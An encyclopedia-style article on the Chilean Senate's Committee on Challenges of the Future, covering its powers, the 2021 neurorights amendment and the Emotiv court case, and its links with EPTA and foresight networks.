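# Chile's Senate Committee on Challenges of the Future and its work on neurorights, AI law and technology assessment

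## Origins of the committee, and who holds Chile's seat in the European network

The Committee on Challenges of the Future, Science, Technology and Innovation is a five-member standing committee of the Senate, the upper house of Chile's National Congress. It is best known for promoting the 2021 constitutional amendment that protects brain activity, and it is now working through the country's artificial intelligence bill. It also gave rise to a yearly science festival and a series of books of policy proposals, and it keeps in contact with other parliaments' committees for the future, which deal with long-term questions.

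Chile's associate in the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) is Parliamentary Technical Advisory (ATP, after its Spanish name), not the committee. ATP is the research service for legislators at the Library of the National Congress, which serves both the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies. Outsiders easily mistake the Library for the committee because Library staff advise the committee and the Library's press publishes the committee's books.

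### The committee's beginnings and its powers

Guido Girardi, the senator who did most to create the committee, traced the idea to conversations in 2011 with the Chilean Academy of Sciences and a group of universities. In his introduction to Senado de Chile's *Chile tiene Futuro desde sus Territorios* (2022), the committee's account of its work, he argued that political institutions from the industrial age could not keep pace with digital technology, and that Congress needed what he called a laboratory of social innovation, where scientists, philosophers, artists and politicians would think together. In her prologue to the same book, Ximena Rincón, then president of the Senate, listed the founders as Girardi, Carlos Cantero, Jovino Novoa, Francisco Chahuán and herself.

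*Gobernanza anticipatoria y prospectiva legislativa* (Medina Vásquez, Pizarro and Bustamante, 2025), a study for the United Nations economic commission for Latin America, also dates the committee to 2011, the year of the Congress's bicentenary. The committee seems to have become permanent a little later. The Senate's rules of procedure, *Reglamento del Senado* (Senado de Chile, 2025), list it twenty-first among 27 permanent committees, with footnotes citing rule changes of 14 March 2012 and 2 September 2015. The footnotes give only the dates, but the 2012 change is more likely to have made the committee permanent.

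The Senate elects the committee's five members for a four-year legislative period, on a proposal from the Senate's president, and party groups can replace them during that period. The members choose their chair by majority. Girardi chaired the committee in the 2018–2022 period, alongside Chahuán, Carolina Goic, Juan Antonio Coloma and Alfonso de Urresti. Chahuán then succeeded Girardi as general editor of the committee's books, with a volume on its work in 2022 and 2023.

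The committee's power over a bill depends on the bill's stage. A Chilean bill starts in one chamber, its first constitutional stage, and then goes to the other, its second. If the second chamber changes the text, the bill returns to the first. If the two chambers still disagree, five senators and five deputies form a mixed committee to draft a compromise. The senators normally come from the committee that studied the bill.

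Inside the Senate, the usual path runs as follows:

1. The bill goes to a committee according to its subject, and that committee writes a first report.
2. The full Senate debates the bill's fundamental ideas and votes on whether to legislate at all. A yes at this point is approval in general. It settles none of the details.
3. The President of the Republic, or up to five senators acting together, may then propose amendments before a deadline.
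4. The committee takes the bill back and writes a second report, in which it recommends accepting, rejecting or altering each amendment.
5. The full Senate debates the bill article by article. Articles that nobody has tried to change normally pass without a vote, and the President or ten senators can revive an amendment that the committee turned down.

A substitute amendment (*indicación sustitutiva*) replaces the whole text of a bill, but it must keep the original's fundamental ideas. Senators also may not use amendments to legislate on matters that the constitution reserves to the President, so the government can rewrite a bill more freely than the committee can.

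The committee has considerable control over the wording and pace of bills. It can summon officials through their superiors, take advice from any specialist and hear whomever it likes. If it leaves a bill untouched for two years, the bill is automatically archived, unless the Chamber of Deputies has already approved it. But any two members can require the chair to put a pending matter on the agenda, normally within sixty days. Senators from outside the committee may attend, speak and propose amendments, though they cannot vote. When the Senate sends a bill to several committees in turn, each one works on the text that the previous one reported, and the Finance Committee examines the cost. None of these powers is unique to this committee, which is formally one of 27.

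### Congreso Futuro, the working groups and the 2022 book

The committee worked in an unusual way, drawing subjects and contacts from Congreso Futuro, the annual festival that grew out of it. Since its first edition in 2011, the festival has brought Nobel laureates, scientists and philosophers to Chile to speak in public about subjects such as climate change, genetics and artificial intelligence. The fourteenth edition was due to run in Santiago from 13 to 18 January 2025, with activities in every region of the country, according to the news outlet Mediabanco. The senators could take up topics raised at the festival, and people who had advised the committee could also speak there.

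Between festivals, the committee convened working groups of academics, business people and officials. The Consejo del Futuro, a technical office of the Senate, coordinated them. Felipe Rivera, an adviser at the Library, described the procedure in a chapter of the 2022 book by the Senado de Chile. First, someone in the committee's network alerts it to a new development. The senators then weigh how deeply it could change people's lives, society or the environment, and how soon, from the four or five years of an electoral cycle to the very long term. If they decide to take it up, they call in experts and agree on a goal. Scientists define the problem and sketch possible scenarios, lawyers turn the conclusions into legal language, and the senators debate the result.

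Rivera distinguished three possible products: a bill, a national plan addressed to the government, or a study of future scenarios. The national plan exists largely because, under the constitution, only the President may introduce bills that involve public spending. A committee that wants a hydrogen industry or a satellite programme therefore cannot create one through legislation, but it can publish a plan and try to persuade the government to adopt it.

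Girardi gave several examples of this working. A group on artificial intelligence produced a document that the committee gave to President Sebastián Piñera, and Girardi credited the document with laying the foundations of Chile's AI policy. The committee also presented its green hydrogen proposal to Piñera, whose government later set up a hydrogen commission. But Girardi was describing his own committee's successes, and the government may already have intended to act before the committee approached it.

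The book runs to 544 pages and gathers the results of fifteen such efforts. Seven chapters cover public policy:

- space
- university research
- genomic medicine
- scenarios for 2050
- the future of work
- data centres
- food systems

Five more propose national strategies for artificial intelligence, green hydrogen, forestry, farming native marine species, and low-emission mining. Only three of the fifteen led to bills: one on neurorights (legal protections for mental integrity, brain activity and the data drawn from it), one on digital platforms and one on clinical training.

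According to *Anticipating tomorrow*, a case study from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, the book drew on discussions with more than 600 scientists and experts over five years. Girardi put the mining group at more than 150 participants, and the hydrogen and aquaculture groups at more than 100 each. These are large numbers for a committee of five, but they measure attendance and are little evidence of how much any one participant shaped the text.

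The mining group's influence is hard to determine. IPU presents the group's work as leading to the new mining tax that Congress approved in 2023, after four years of deliberation in the Senate. Girardi made the narrower claim that the group was fundamental in preparing a royalty proposal, which the senators then submitted as amendments to a bill already under debate. That is a real contribution, but it does not establish that the tax would have failed or looked very different without the group.

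Girardi wrote that university rectors, members of the Academy of Sciences and research centres could present bills that the committee had to process, an arrangement he called unique in the world. The Senate's rules contain no such right. Under those rules, bills begin with a message from the President or a motion by legislators. According to Rivera's chapter, which fits the rules better, outside experts have a voice but no vote, and the senators alone are responsible for the laws they pass. Girardi was presumably describing a political promise that the senators would put their own names to proposals from the universities.

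Medina Vásquez and colleagues admire the committee and recommend it as a model for the region, but they too report difficulty in turning its discussions about the future into concrete, long-term policy. That judgement seems fair, since twelve of the fifteen projects in the 2022 book ended as studies or proposals. Part of the cause is that only the President can introduce spending bills, a limit that no working method can overcome.

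### EPTA and its Chilean associate

Much of what the working groups did resembles technology assessment (TA), the study of a technology's likely effects on society to inform political decisions. TA applies several disciplines to one question. An assessment of data centres, for instance, might ask engineers about electricity demand, economists about jobs and lawyers about who controls the data, and then give legislators the combined findings.

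EPTA joins bodies that do this work for parliaments. It dates from 1990, when it began under the patronage of Enrique Barón Crespo, then president of the European Parliament. A Council of legislators and representatives of advisory boards steers it, and the presidency passes to a different member each year, along with the duty of hosting the annual conference. Under EPTA's *Organisational rules*, a full member must meet six criteria:

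1. It operates in Europe, as the Council of Europe defines it.
2. It is devoted to TA or related activities.
3. It serves the parliament.
4. It has its own budget and secretariat.
5. It is competent in questions with a scientific and technological component.
6. It applies in writing.

No Chilean body can meet the first of these, but the rules allow the Council to admit as an associate a notable TA unit that has a programme and the resources to carry it out but falls short on location, on budget and secretariat, or on scientific competence. Associates take part in all of EPTA's activities and can join its common research projects. They have no vote in the Council, which decides on cooperation within the network and on who may join.

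The Library of the National Congress, through its ATP, has held Chile's seat as an associate of the European network, EPTA, since November 2017. EPTA's page *Chile* gives the ATP's name and the date, and its notice *A warm welcome to Portugal and Chile!* names the Library. Neither mentions the Senate committee. For a time, EPTA had two Latin American associates, the Chilean one and an office that serves the Mexican Congress. By March 2026 the Mexican office was no longer listed in EPTA's *Associates*, which left Chile as the only Latin American country among the network's ten associates and fourteen full members.

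The ATP is a general research service rather than a specialised TA office. It started in 2006 as the successor to a unit that the Library had created in 2000 to support the legislative process. EPTA describes a staff of 40 researchers in five areas:

- social policies
- science, technology and natural resources
- economy
- defence, government and international relations
- legal analysis

An essential part of their job is to support committees in both chambers and follow the debate on important bills. They also try to narrow the information gap between Congress and the government, which can draw on whole ministries. The ATP's claim to practise TA depends on a broad definition that includes technical and legal analysis of how technological, economic and social developments affect the drafting of laws.

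The researchers regularly write specialised documents, which according to EPTA vary in depth and in how confidential they must be. The public can read them in Spanish.

In Finland, by contrast, the parliament's Committee for the Future is itself a full member of EPTA. Parliament set up the committee in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000, and it has seventeen members, all of them members of parliament. Medina Vásquez and colleagues stress its freedom to set its own agenda. Once every electoral term, the government sends parliament a report on issues ten to twenty years ahead, and the committee leads parliament's work on the subject. It also writes reports for other committees on topics such as technological development and renewable energy.

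EPTA's rules recognise permanent parliamentary committees as one form of technology assessment, alongside units within a parliament's administration and independent institutes. Chile's seat went to an administrative unit, the ATP. The choice matters because the ATP and the committee have different obligations to legislators.

The committee is a political body whose members belong to parties and promote bills, as senators are elected to do. All five members of the 2018–2022 committee signed the neurorights bill. The ATP, by contrast, is required to be politically neutral. It has to be as useful to a senator who opposes the neurorights bill as to the five who wrote it, which would be hard if its researchers campaigned for the bill.

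In practice, the Library and the committee are not fully separate. The committee's 2022 book credits eight Library advisers, and one of them, Rivera, closed his chapter by calling the committee's experience successful and socially recognised. The Library can explain how a committee works without breaking its rule of neutrality, but this praise goes further. Formally, the committee has no seat of its own in EPTA, though it can benefit from the network's work through the Library, as any committee of either chamber can.

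## Protecting brain activity in the constitution, 2019 to 2026

The amendment protecting brain activity, which became Law 21.383 in October 2021, began as an idea from a guest speaker at Congreso Futuro. Supporters called it the first such protection in any constitution.

### Rafael Yuste and the five rights

Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University, spoke at Congreso Futuro three times. According to Girardi, Yuste used his second visit to describe the scientific community's worries about neurotechnology. These devices connect directly to the nervous system, and some, such as cochlear implants for deafness, were already used to treat patients. Yuste feared that similar devices would eventually let companies read or alter what goes on in a person's mind.

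Together with Sara Goering, Yuste led the Morningside Group, which brought together about 25 specialists in neuroscience, artificial intelligence and ethics. The group set out its position in the journal *Nature* in 2017. The senators later credited it with proposing five new human rights, which they listed as follows:

1. mental privacy, covering a person's brain data
2. personal identity and autonomy
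3. free will and self-determination
4. fair access to technologies that enhance mental ability
5. protection from bias in algorithms and automated decisions

The Library's researchers had a separate, advisory role. Library analysts attended the committee's hearings, and in 2019 the ATP produced a paper on the challenges of connecting brains to computers. In the motion proposing the amendment, the senators cited the paper's account of how much governments were spending on brain research. This is a clear case of something like technology assessment contributing to a Chilean constitutional text, though the senators chose the remedy and used the paper for background.

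### Two bills and three drafts

In October 2020 the committee's five members introduced a constitutional amendment (bill 13.827-19) to establish the right and an ordinary bill on neuroprotection (13.828-19) to supply the rules. Girardi wanted the ordinary bill to give neural data the same legal status as organs, so that using the data would require the kind of consent needed for a transplant.

*Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's compilation of motions, reports and debates, documents the amendment's progress through the Senate. The first draft prohibited any authority or individual from using technology to "increase, decrease or disturb" a person's integrity without due consent. Under the draft, only a law could limit the right or set the terms of consent.

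The committee heard scientists, university rectors and a few lawyers over four sessions in October and November 2020. It then approved the amendment in general by five votes to none, with Juan Pablo Letelier voting in place of De Urresti. It approved the neuroprotection bill at about the same time, according to La Tercera's *Neurodatos*.

On 16 December the full Senate also approved the amendment in general, with 37 votes. It needed 29, two thirds of the 43 senators in office. Senator Francisco Huenchumilla voted yes but pointed out that the constitution already protected psychological integrity. He also noted that the lawyer consulted by the committee specialised in litigation, and asked the committee to hear professors of constitutional law. José Miguel Insulza, who had abstained, said he shared these doubts and changed his vote to yes. Eduardo Aldunate, a constitutional law professor,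 attended the next round of hearings.

In January 2021, President Piñera, Girardi and Coloma each proposed a change to the text. Piñera's version said only that science and technology should serve people and respect their life and integrity, and did not mention the brain. Girardi's was much stronger. It created a right to "cerebral inviolability" and allowed access to neuronal activity only with consent and in cases set by law. Coloma proposed protecting identity and freedom against changes caused by any medical intervention.

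The science minister, Andrés Couve, a neuroscientist, then worked out a common text with the senators' advisers. It kept the government's general principle and added a reference to brain activity. Paulina Ramos, a bioethics lawyer at the Catholic University, suggested adding the word "mental" to "physical and psychological integrity". Lorena Donoso, who taught law and technology at the University of Chile, disagreed. She thought the clause should cover any technology, and that with this addition judges might read it as being only about neurorights.

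The committee left the word out and approved the common text by three votes to none. The Senate passed it with 39 votes on 21 April 2021. Girardi told the chamber that the Morningside Group had written the whole amendment. That may be true of the first draft, but the text the Senate voted on came from the negotiation with the government.

The amendment then went to the Chamber of Deputies, and the two chambers did not agree at first. Senado de Chile's *Sesión 76ª, en martes 21 de septiembre de 2021* (2021) lists a report on it from a mixed committee. The Senate's April text only required the future law to "strive towards" safeguarding brain activity, whereas the final version requires the law to safeguard it. The final version also lets the law set "restrictions" on the use of technology, as well as requirements and conditions.

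### What the clause protects, and what it leaves to a later law

Law 21.383 added two sentences to Article 19 No. 1, the part of the constitution that guarantees life and physical and psychological integrity. They contain four elements:

1. Scientific and technological development "shall be at the service of people". This is a principle to guide judges and legislators, and it is too general to settle many disputes by itself.
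2. That development must respect life and physical and psychological integrity. This binds directly, but Article 19 already guaranteed both.
3. A law "shall regulate the requirements, conditions and restrictions" for using science and technology on people. This is an instruction to Congress.
4. That law must especially safeguard brain activity and the information that comes from it. This is the new part.

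Read literally, the clause requires a future law to protect brain activity. It does not give people ownership of their brain data or require companies to get consent before collecting it. The first draft included consent, identity and freedom, but the final text does not. The final text also omits fair access to enhancement and protection from algorithmic bias. Of Yuste's five rights, only mental privacy has a recognisable counterpart in the clause, and Congress still has to define its content.

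The clause has some immediate force because it is in Article 19 No. 1. Anyone who believes a right in that provision has been violated can file a protection action, a type of constitutional claim, with a court of appeals. The senators put the clause there partly for this reason.

The neuroprotection bill was supposed to supply the detail. *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología* (Reche Tello, 2021) divides the bill into definitions, prohibitions, limits on consent and duties of the state. The version before the committee in 2020 banned intrusions into neuronal connections and required consent forms to list possible physical, cognitive and emotional effects. It also required the state to promote fair access to neurotechnology.

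Yuste explained that a brain-computer device sold in Chile at the time would have come under consumer law, which offered little protection. He said the bill would require sellers to treat it like a medical device. Medical panels would decide who could enhance their mental abilities, as they decide who receives a transplant, so that access would not depend on money.

The bill moved more slowly than the amendment. *Neuroderechos en Chile*, a critique by Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri written after the Supreme Court's ruling of August 2023, still described the bill as pending. It is unclear whether it advanced between then and late 2026. Without such a law, judges have to decide for themselves what safeguarding brain activity requires.

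### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi brought the test case himself. Emotiv, a San Francisco company, sells a wireless headset called Insight, whose sensors record the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. Cornejo-Plaza (2024) calls this information neurodata. The headset arrived at Girardi's home on 21 March 2022. He opened an account, accepted the company's terms twice and recorded his brain activity. Because he had the free licence rather than the paid one, he could not export the recordings, which stayed in Emotiv's cloud.

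He claimed that this exposed him to hacking, re-identification, surveillance and the sale or reuse of his data, according to Corte Suprema de Chile (2023). He also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after users closed their accounts. He asked the courts to make the company change its privacy policy for Chilean users, stop selling Insight in Chile until it did, and delete his data.

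Emotiv had a reasonable defence. Insight was not a medical device, and Girardi had expressly consented to the processing of his data. The company said he could have withdrawn consent at any time, but had never asked to and had ignored its emails. It called the risks hypothetical and common to any platform that handles personal data. Emotiv also said it followed the European Union's data protection rules, which were stricter than Chile's, and kept only anonymised data for research. It argued that such data counted as statistics under Chilean law and fell outside the privacy statute.

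The government agencies that reported to the court gave Girardi's case limited support. The Public Health Institute said the Insight headset needed no health authorisation or registration, and the Health Ministry agreed. Customs, however, said the headset required an import certificate and that the agency could not find one.

The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected the claim on 24 May 2023. On 9 August the Supreme Court reversed that decision and discarded most of the lower court's reasoning. It began with the new clause, which it called a direct mandate of protection, and quoted the senators' 2020 motion to explain the clause's purpose. It then cited international declarations on science and human rights.

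The most concrete step in the judges' argument relied on an older statute, Law 20.120, which requires prior, express and informed consent for scientific research on people. They held that Emotiv could not avoid this requirement by anonymising the data and calling it statistics, or treat a customer's acceptance of the terms of sale as consent to research. It needed specific consent that also stated the purpose of the research.

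The court also said that the authorities had to examine such technology before anyone sold or used it in Chile. It found that Emotiv had violated psychological integrity and privacy by marketing Insight without all the relevant authorisations and without an assessment by the health authority.

The court's order was narrower than its reasoning. It required the Public Health Institute and customs to evaluate the device using their existing powers, and Emotiv to delete Girardi's data. The court did not ban sales, order a new privacy policy, or mention deleting other users' recordings.

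The result probably depended less on the 2021 amendment than the case's fame suggests. The research-consent statute, the right to privacy and the missing customs certificate were all independent of the amendment, and together they could have supported much of the result. The amendment seems to matter most for the demand that the health authority assess the headset. The authority had told the court that the law required no such authorisation, and the judges cited no specific health rule to the contrary. They relied on the novelty of the technology and the special care that brain activity deserved.

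That is also the weakest part of the ruling, because it faults a company for lacking an assessment that the responsible agency said it did not need. Bravo Alliende (2024), in *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas*, treats the judgment as a question of how far courts should defer to expert agencies. A statute could have settled which devices need review and who carries it out, but there was none, so the court improvised.

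### The main objections

Critics have asked whether Chile needed the amendment. The constitution already protected psychological integrity and privacy, and an earlier reform had added protection for personal data. Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák examine this question in *Acerca de la necesidad de proteger constitucionalmente la actividad e información cerebral*. Evidence given to the committee also supports the doubt. Ciro Colombara, the litigator it consulted, was working with lawyers on a survey of 14 countries. None had specific rules on brain data, but most had laws on sensitive data, and most considered brain data to be sensitive data.

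Colombara replied that privacy covers only part of the problem. A company that reads somebody's thoughts invades their privacy, but one that makes them want or believe something takes away their ability to decide, which privacy law was not designed to address. This is a good argument for protecting integrity as well as privacy. It is a weaker argument for the clause that Congress adopted, which relies on the constitution's existing idea of integrity and drops the first draft's ban on altering it. The clause's strongest practical justification is that it obliges Congress to legislate, which Congress has been slow to do.

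Several witnesses also found the reform's conceptual and legal foundations vague, and López Silva and Madrid (2022) later examined those foundations. María Teresa Muñoz, of the Catholic University of Maule, thought "disturb" too strong a word, and asked whether the first draft would allow somebody to disturb another person's integrity if that person consented. The line between ordinary influence and interference is also unclear. Ennio Vivaldi, the rector of the University of Chile, supported the project but observed that a mother touching her child's head releases substances in the brain much like those involved in tranquillisers.

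Girardi's own examples made it harder to tell which technologies neurorights cover. In the hearings he moved from brain implants to Facebook, Tinder and Pokémon Go, all of which he regarded as ways of programming people. Neurorights that covered every technology that changes behaviour would apply to most of the digital economy.

The sponsors replied that they had deliberately left the right open, so that laws and court decisions could develop it as the technology changed. Constitutions often leave such precision to laws and courts, but the neuroprotection bill had its own problems. Pedro Maldonado, a neuroscientist at the University of Chile, noted that the bill defined neural data by the activity patterns of neurons. A company could avoid the rule by measuring blood flow in the brain instead.

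Maldonado also said the proposed consent form would probably slow new research, because scientists do not know enough about the nervous system to list every emotional and cognitive effect of a device. Eduardo Hebel, the rector of the University of La Frontera, said Chile's law on patients' rights had already driven clinical trials abroad. Ramos warned that an existing rule on research had in practice excluded people with disabilities.

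Yuste answered that the health code could resolve many of these difficulties, and Girardi said that nobody intended to obstruct useful research. Lorena Echeverría, a philosopher at the Catholic University of the Most Holy Concepción, offered a better compromise: a consent form need not describe every possible effect in depth, but it must tell people that such risks exist. The bill's details endanger research much more than the constitutional clause does. Still, the Emotiv ruling makes it harder for researchers to reuse consumers' recordings without asking those consumers again, even if the researchers remove the names.

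Finally, the technology was immature when Congress acted. Yuste told the committee in 2020 that no neurotechnology product then on sale was worrying. Facebook's project to turn thoughts into text had got as far as moving a cursor, and its next goal was a vocabulary of a hundred words. Girardi, however, told the Senate that existing devices could read a person's unconscious and insert a false life story without the brain noticing, which went far beyond any product Yuste had described.

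The argument for acting early did not depend on those claims. Girardi and Goic both said that Congress had waited too long to regulate personal data and that by then the platforms were too powerful. The Emotiv case partly supports them, because a headset that records brain signals was on sale within two years of the first hearing. But the dispute was about stored data, consent and paperwork, and did not involve anyone reading or controlling Girardi's thoughts.

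### Neurorights in other countries

From the start, the committee wanted other countries to copy Chile. Girardi spoke of taking the project to Latin American bodies and the United Nations, and Piñera planned to raise it in Prosur, a forum of South American governments. The director Werner Herzog attended one session while making a documentary on the subject.

Most early claims of influence came from the project's own promoters. Yuste told the committee that advisers to US President-elect Joe Biden had requested a paper on neurotechnology, and that the draft held up Chile as an example. He also mentioned Spain's Charter of Digital Rights, which included neurorights. Spain presented its charter while the Chilean amendment was still in committee, and Yuste's group was promoting the same ideas internationally, so it is at least as plausible that both countries drew on the group's work as that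 Spain borrowed from Chile.

Similar proposals later appeared elsewhere in Latin America. In Mexico, Lagunes Soto Ruíz proposed a general law on neurorights and neurotechnologies in *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto por el que se expide la Ley* (2024). In Argentina, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Ley de Protección de la Actividad Cerebral, Privacidad Mental y Neurodatos* (2025) would protect brain activity, mental privacy, mental identity, cognitive liberty and neurodata. The Argentine bill pairs brain activity with the data drawn from it, much as the Chilean clause does, but this does not establish that its drafters worked from the Chilean text. The rest of their list is closer to the Morningside Group's proposals than to anything in Chile's constitution.

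## Contacts with European and Latin American legislatures, 2017 to 2026

Chile could influence other parliaments through its ways of working as well as its laws. The Library has contacts with European technology assessment (TA) offices through EPTA, and the committee has contacts with Latin American parliaments through meetings of committees for the future. These two sets of contacts have run largely separately and have mostly dealt with different things, so they are not evidence that Chile has connected Latin American legislatures with European TA.

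The committee's meetings are mainly about foresight, which means exploring several possible futures to make better decisions now. In a foresight exercise, participants might sketch different versions of working life in 2050 and ask which laws would still work in each. Technology assessment, by contrast, usually starts from a particular technology.

Foresight and technology assessment (TA) overlap. Both use scenarios and surveys of experts, and Finland's Committee for the Future does both. *Using Strategic Foresight in Parliaments*, a presentation by Medina Vásquez to legislators from across the Americas, listed the German parliament's TA office as an example of foresight, alongside the Finnish and Chilean committees. Still, a parliament can set up a committee for the future without gaining anyone who can carry out a technology assessment.

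### The Library's work with EPTA

The ATP, the Library's research service, was doing something like TA long before it joined the EPTA network in 2017. In *Parliamentary technology assessment (PTA) in Latin America*, Roberts (2024) found that the Chilean office, active since 2006, and the Brazilian one, active since 1993, had developed TA-like documents and procedures without any grounding in TA theory. He thought they were probably responding to difficult political questions about climate change and new technologies. Roberts knows the Chilean case first-hand, as he is the ATP's contact person for EPTA. By his account, the ATP cannot have learned the basics of TA from EPTA, though joining may have given its researchers a clearer idea of what they were doing.

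Some of this work takes the form of short scientific reports called *informes de frontera* ("frontier reports"). The fourth, *Uso de fibra óptica submarina como sensores sísmicos en Chile* (Roberts and Quintanilla, April 2024), covers the use of undersea fibre-optic cables to detect earthquakes. This is a typical subject for technology assessment because using communications cables for public safety raises questions about ownership and access to data as well as engineering.

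The ATP also consults outside experts. In June 2024, Roberts (2024), in *Consulta experta*, reported on a consultation about the AI bill then before Congress. He asked legal and technology specialists from universities, business and civil society about the proposed regulation, using a variation of the Delphi method. A standard Delphi study works like this:

1. The organisers choose a panel and send each member the same questions.
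2. The members answer separately, usually without knowing who else said what, so that nobody defers to the most senior person in the room.
3. The organisers summarise the answers and send the summary back to the panel.
4. The members can then revise their answers. The organisers repeat the process until opinions settle, or until it is clear where the panel disagrees.

The method suits a politically neutral service because the researchers can report what specialists think of a bill without taking a position themselves. Its main weakness is the choice of panel, since a group with many company lawyers would probably give different answers from one with many digital rights campaigners, however carefully the organisers handled the rounds.

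It is unclear whether the ATP took the method from EPTA, because Delphi surveys are common well outside European TA and Medina Vásquez recommends them to legislators as a foresight tool. EPTA lists the consultation in its database of members' publications, but the entry gives only a brief English description of the panel and method and a link to the report in Spanish, so European researchers who cannot read Spanish would learn little more than that the consultation took place.

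### Chile's absence from EPTA's AI reports

EPTA's annual reports are the most obvious place for the ATP to share its work. *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, published in October 2024, contains chapters by 19 EPTA members and associates about their own countries or regions. The chapters cover AI in political campaigns, AI in parliaments and public services, and the democratic control of AI. The report has no Chilean chapter, although the ATP had consulted experts on how to regulate AI four months earlier.

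EPTA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has 15 contributors and no Chilean chapter either. EPTA also invited legislators in all its parliaments to answer six questions about generative AI for the report, so the combined results may include some Chilean views.

Missing a report is not unusual, as six of the network's 25 members and associates, including Finland, did not write for the 2024 edition. But distance and associate status do not explain Chile's absence from both reports. Japan and Portugal are also associates, and each has chapters in both. EPTA admitted Portugal's observatory at the same meeting as the Library.

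A shortage of people seems a more likely explanation. Roberts wrote up the AI consultation, co-wrote the fibre-optics report and is the EPTA contact, so the ATP's link with European technology assessment may depend heavily on one researcher.

The Chilean Congress has other European contacts, but they have little to do with technology assessment. Some come through International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. Its *Support to the Chilean Congress* describes a programme of exchanges with European parliaments for legislators and Library staff. The programme was renewed until March 2026 and covers gender equality, citizen participation, environmental challenges such as green hydrogen, and transparency in digital processes.

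### The world summits in Montevideo and Santiago

The committee's largest international meetings have been the world summits of committees for the future. Uruguay's parliament hosted the second summit, on the future of democracy as AI develops, in Montevideo from 25 to 27 September 2023.

Parlamento del Uruguay's agenda, *II Cumbre Mundial de Comisiones de Futuros 2023* (2023), listed speakers from Amazon's cloud business, Meta, Microsoft and IBM, as well as several people from the European Parliament, among them Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two legislators leading its work on the EU's AI Act. Senator Felipe Kast, then a member of the Chilean committee, was scheduled to moderate a discussion of global challenges with officials from the United Nations and regional organisations. Lydia Garrido, an adviser to Uruguay's committee who spoke in the same session as Medina Vásquez, later put attendance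 at more than 300 legislators and experts, with 70 parliaments or countries represented.

On the last day, small groups were to draft recommendations on topics including a global network of committees for the future and proposals for the UN's Summit of the Future, especially on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The meeting gave Latin American legislators direct access to Europeans who were writing technology law. Uruguay deserves most of the credit for that because its parliament hosted the meeting.

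Chile's Senate and the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) organised the third summit, held in Santiago on 13 and 14 January 2025. The organisers addressed the invitation, IPU's *Tercera Cumbre Mundial de Comisiones de Futuro* (2024), to parliaments that already had a committee for the future or were considering one. Each could send two delegates.

The first day took place within that year's Congreso Futuro, and the delegates held their own sessions on the second. The programme, which IPU published under the same title, covered deglobalisation, the ethics of AI, ocean conservation, astronomy and digital life. None of the sessions was about technology assessment or EPTA. The closest item was a half-hour guided tour of the Library on the first morning.

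The organisers also set aside 45 minutes to evaluate how much committees for the future had influenced legislation. The three evaluators were Rodrigo Goñi, who had chaired Uruguay's committee, and Chahuán and De Urresti from Chile's. Nobody from outside the committees was scheduled to present an assessment.

Coloma, who chaired the Chilean committee, was to close the summit by presenting recommendations on training and on parliaments' role in anticipatory governance, which means building foresight into the ordinary work of government and lawmaking. Medina Vásquez and colleagues cite the summit's declaration in support of strengthening this work in Latin American parliaments. Such recommendations are not binding.

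### ECLAC's network and Uruguay's committee

Between the two summits, the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC) started a regional network. In June 2024, ECLAC held the first regional conference of parliamentary committees of the future at its headquarters in Santiago. Legislators came from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Paraguay and Uruguay, along with more than 30 experts.

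According to Caribbean Times' *CARIBBEAN-ECLAC hosting conference of parliamentary committees of the future*, Coloma told the conference that urgent business makes politicians lose sight of what is coming. He wanted the network to let committees exchange experiences. The final declaration marked the network's creation and included recommendations for putting it into practice.

The following month, the Chilean Senate and Uruguay's parliament helped organise an event about the network at the United Nations in New York. ECLAC published the network's first newsletter in November and planned an online course for legislators. So far, the network has mainly offered meetings, information and training.

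Medina Vásquez and colleagues list the main foresight bodies in parliaments around the world, including those of four of the nine countries at the conference: Chile (2012), Brazil (2013), Uruguay (2021) and Paraguay (2022). Chile's committee is the oldest of the four, so the others could have followed its example, but the dates alone do not show that they did.

Uruguay's committee, a special committee of the General Assembly, in which both chambers sit together, developed its own method. Garrido built its procedure around "futures literacy", which teaches people to notice and question their assumptions about the future. The committee consults a wide range of people and runs workshops, then circulates a progress report for comment before writing the final version. Its first large project, in 2021 and 2022, was on the future of work and included workshops on new forms of production, lifelong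 learning and labour regulation. Chile's working groups are closer to expert commissions, and the wider public takes part mainly through the festival.

### The plan for a Chilean foresight agency

The committee also used its foreign contacts to plan a new institution at home. In June 2022 Chahuán, then its chair, asked the Library's Studies Section to analyse France Stratégie, the French government's body for long-term strategy. He wanted to know whether Chile could create something similar.

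The committee then set up a working group under Sergio Bitar, who heads the Chilean Council for Foresight and Strategy. It met 25 times and collected the views of more than 90 people. Senado de Chile's *Gobernanza Anticipatoria* (2024), the committee's book on the project, lists the speakers, who included four former presidents of Chile (Eduardo Frei, Ricardo Lagos, Sebastián Piñera and Michelle Bachelet) and officials from the Spanish and Finnish governments, the European Commission and the European Parliament. Most of these Europeans worked on foresight for governments, so Chile was learning from a different part of Europe's institutions than the one EPTA represents.

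In their prologue, Rincón and Coloma argued that the committee already gave Chile a place to debate the future, but that debate alone was too slow and the country also needed a specialised technical body. Deciding where to put this body is difficult because an office close to the president has more influence over decisions, but the next president may close or ignore it. In *El estado del arte en materia de comisiones de future parlamentarias*, slides prepared for Mexico's Senate, Medina Vásquez (2025) noted this risk and summarised the former presidents' recommendations. They wanted the new body to advise the president but keep its autonomy, to include people from the left and the right, and to consider giving legislators seats on its council.

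The senators first tried a constitutional amendment. In *Proyecto de reforma constitucional* (bill 16.061-07), Chahuán, Órdenes and colleagues (2023) proposed a Strategic Future Agency, arguing that the executive had no institution for long-term thinking. They may have chosen an amendment because senators cannot introduce ordinary bills that involve public spending.

Bill 16.441-19 then incorporated the proposal's main ideas. It would create new institutions for foresight and for knowledge-based sustainable development, and would amend the law that established the science ministry (MinCiencia). MinCiencia later included a chapter on the bill in a report on the ministry's work. It is unclear whether the bill has advanced since, and as of December 2026 there is no sign that it has become law.

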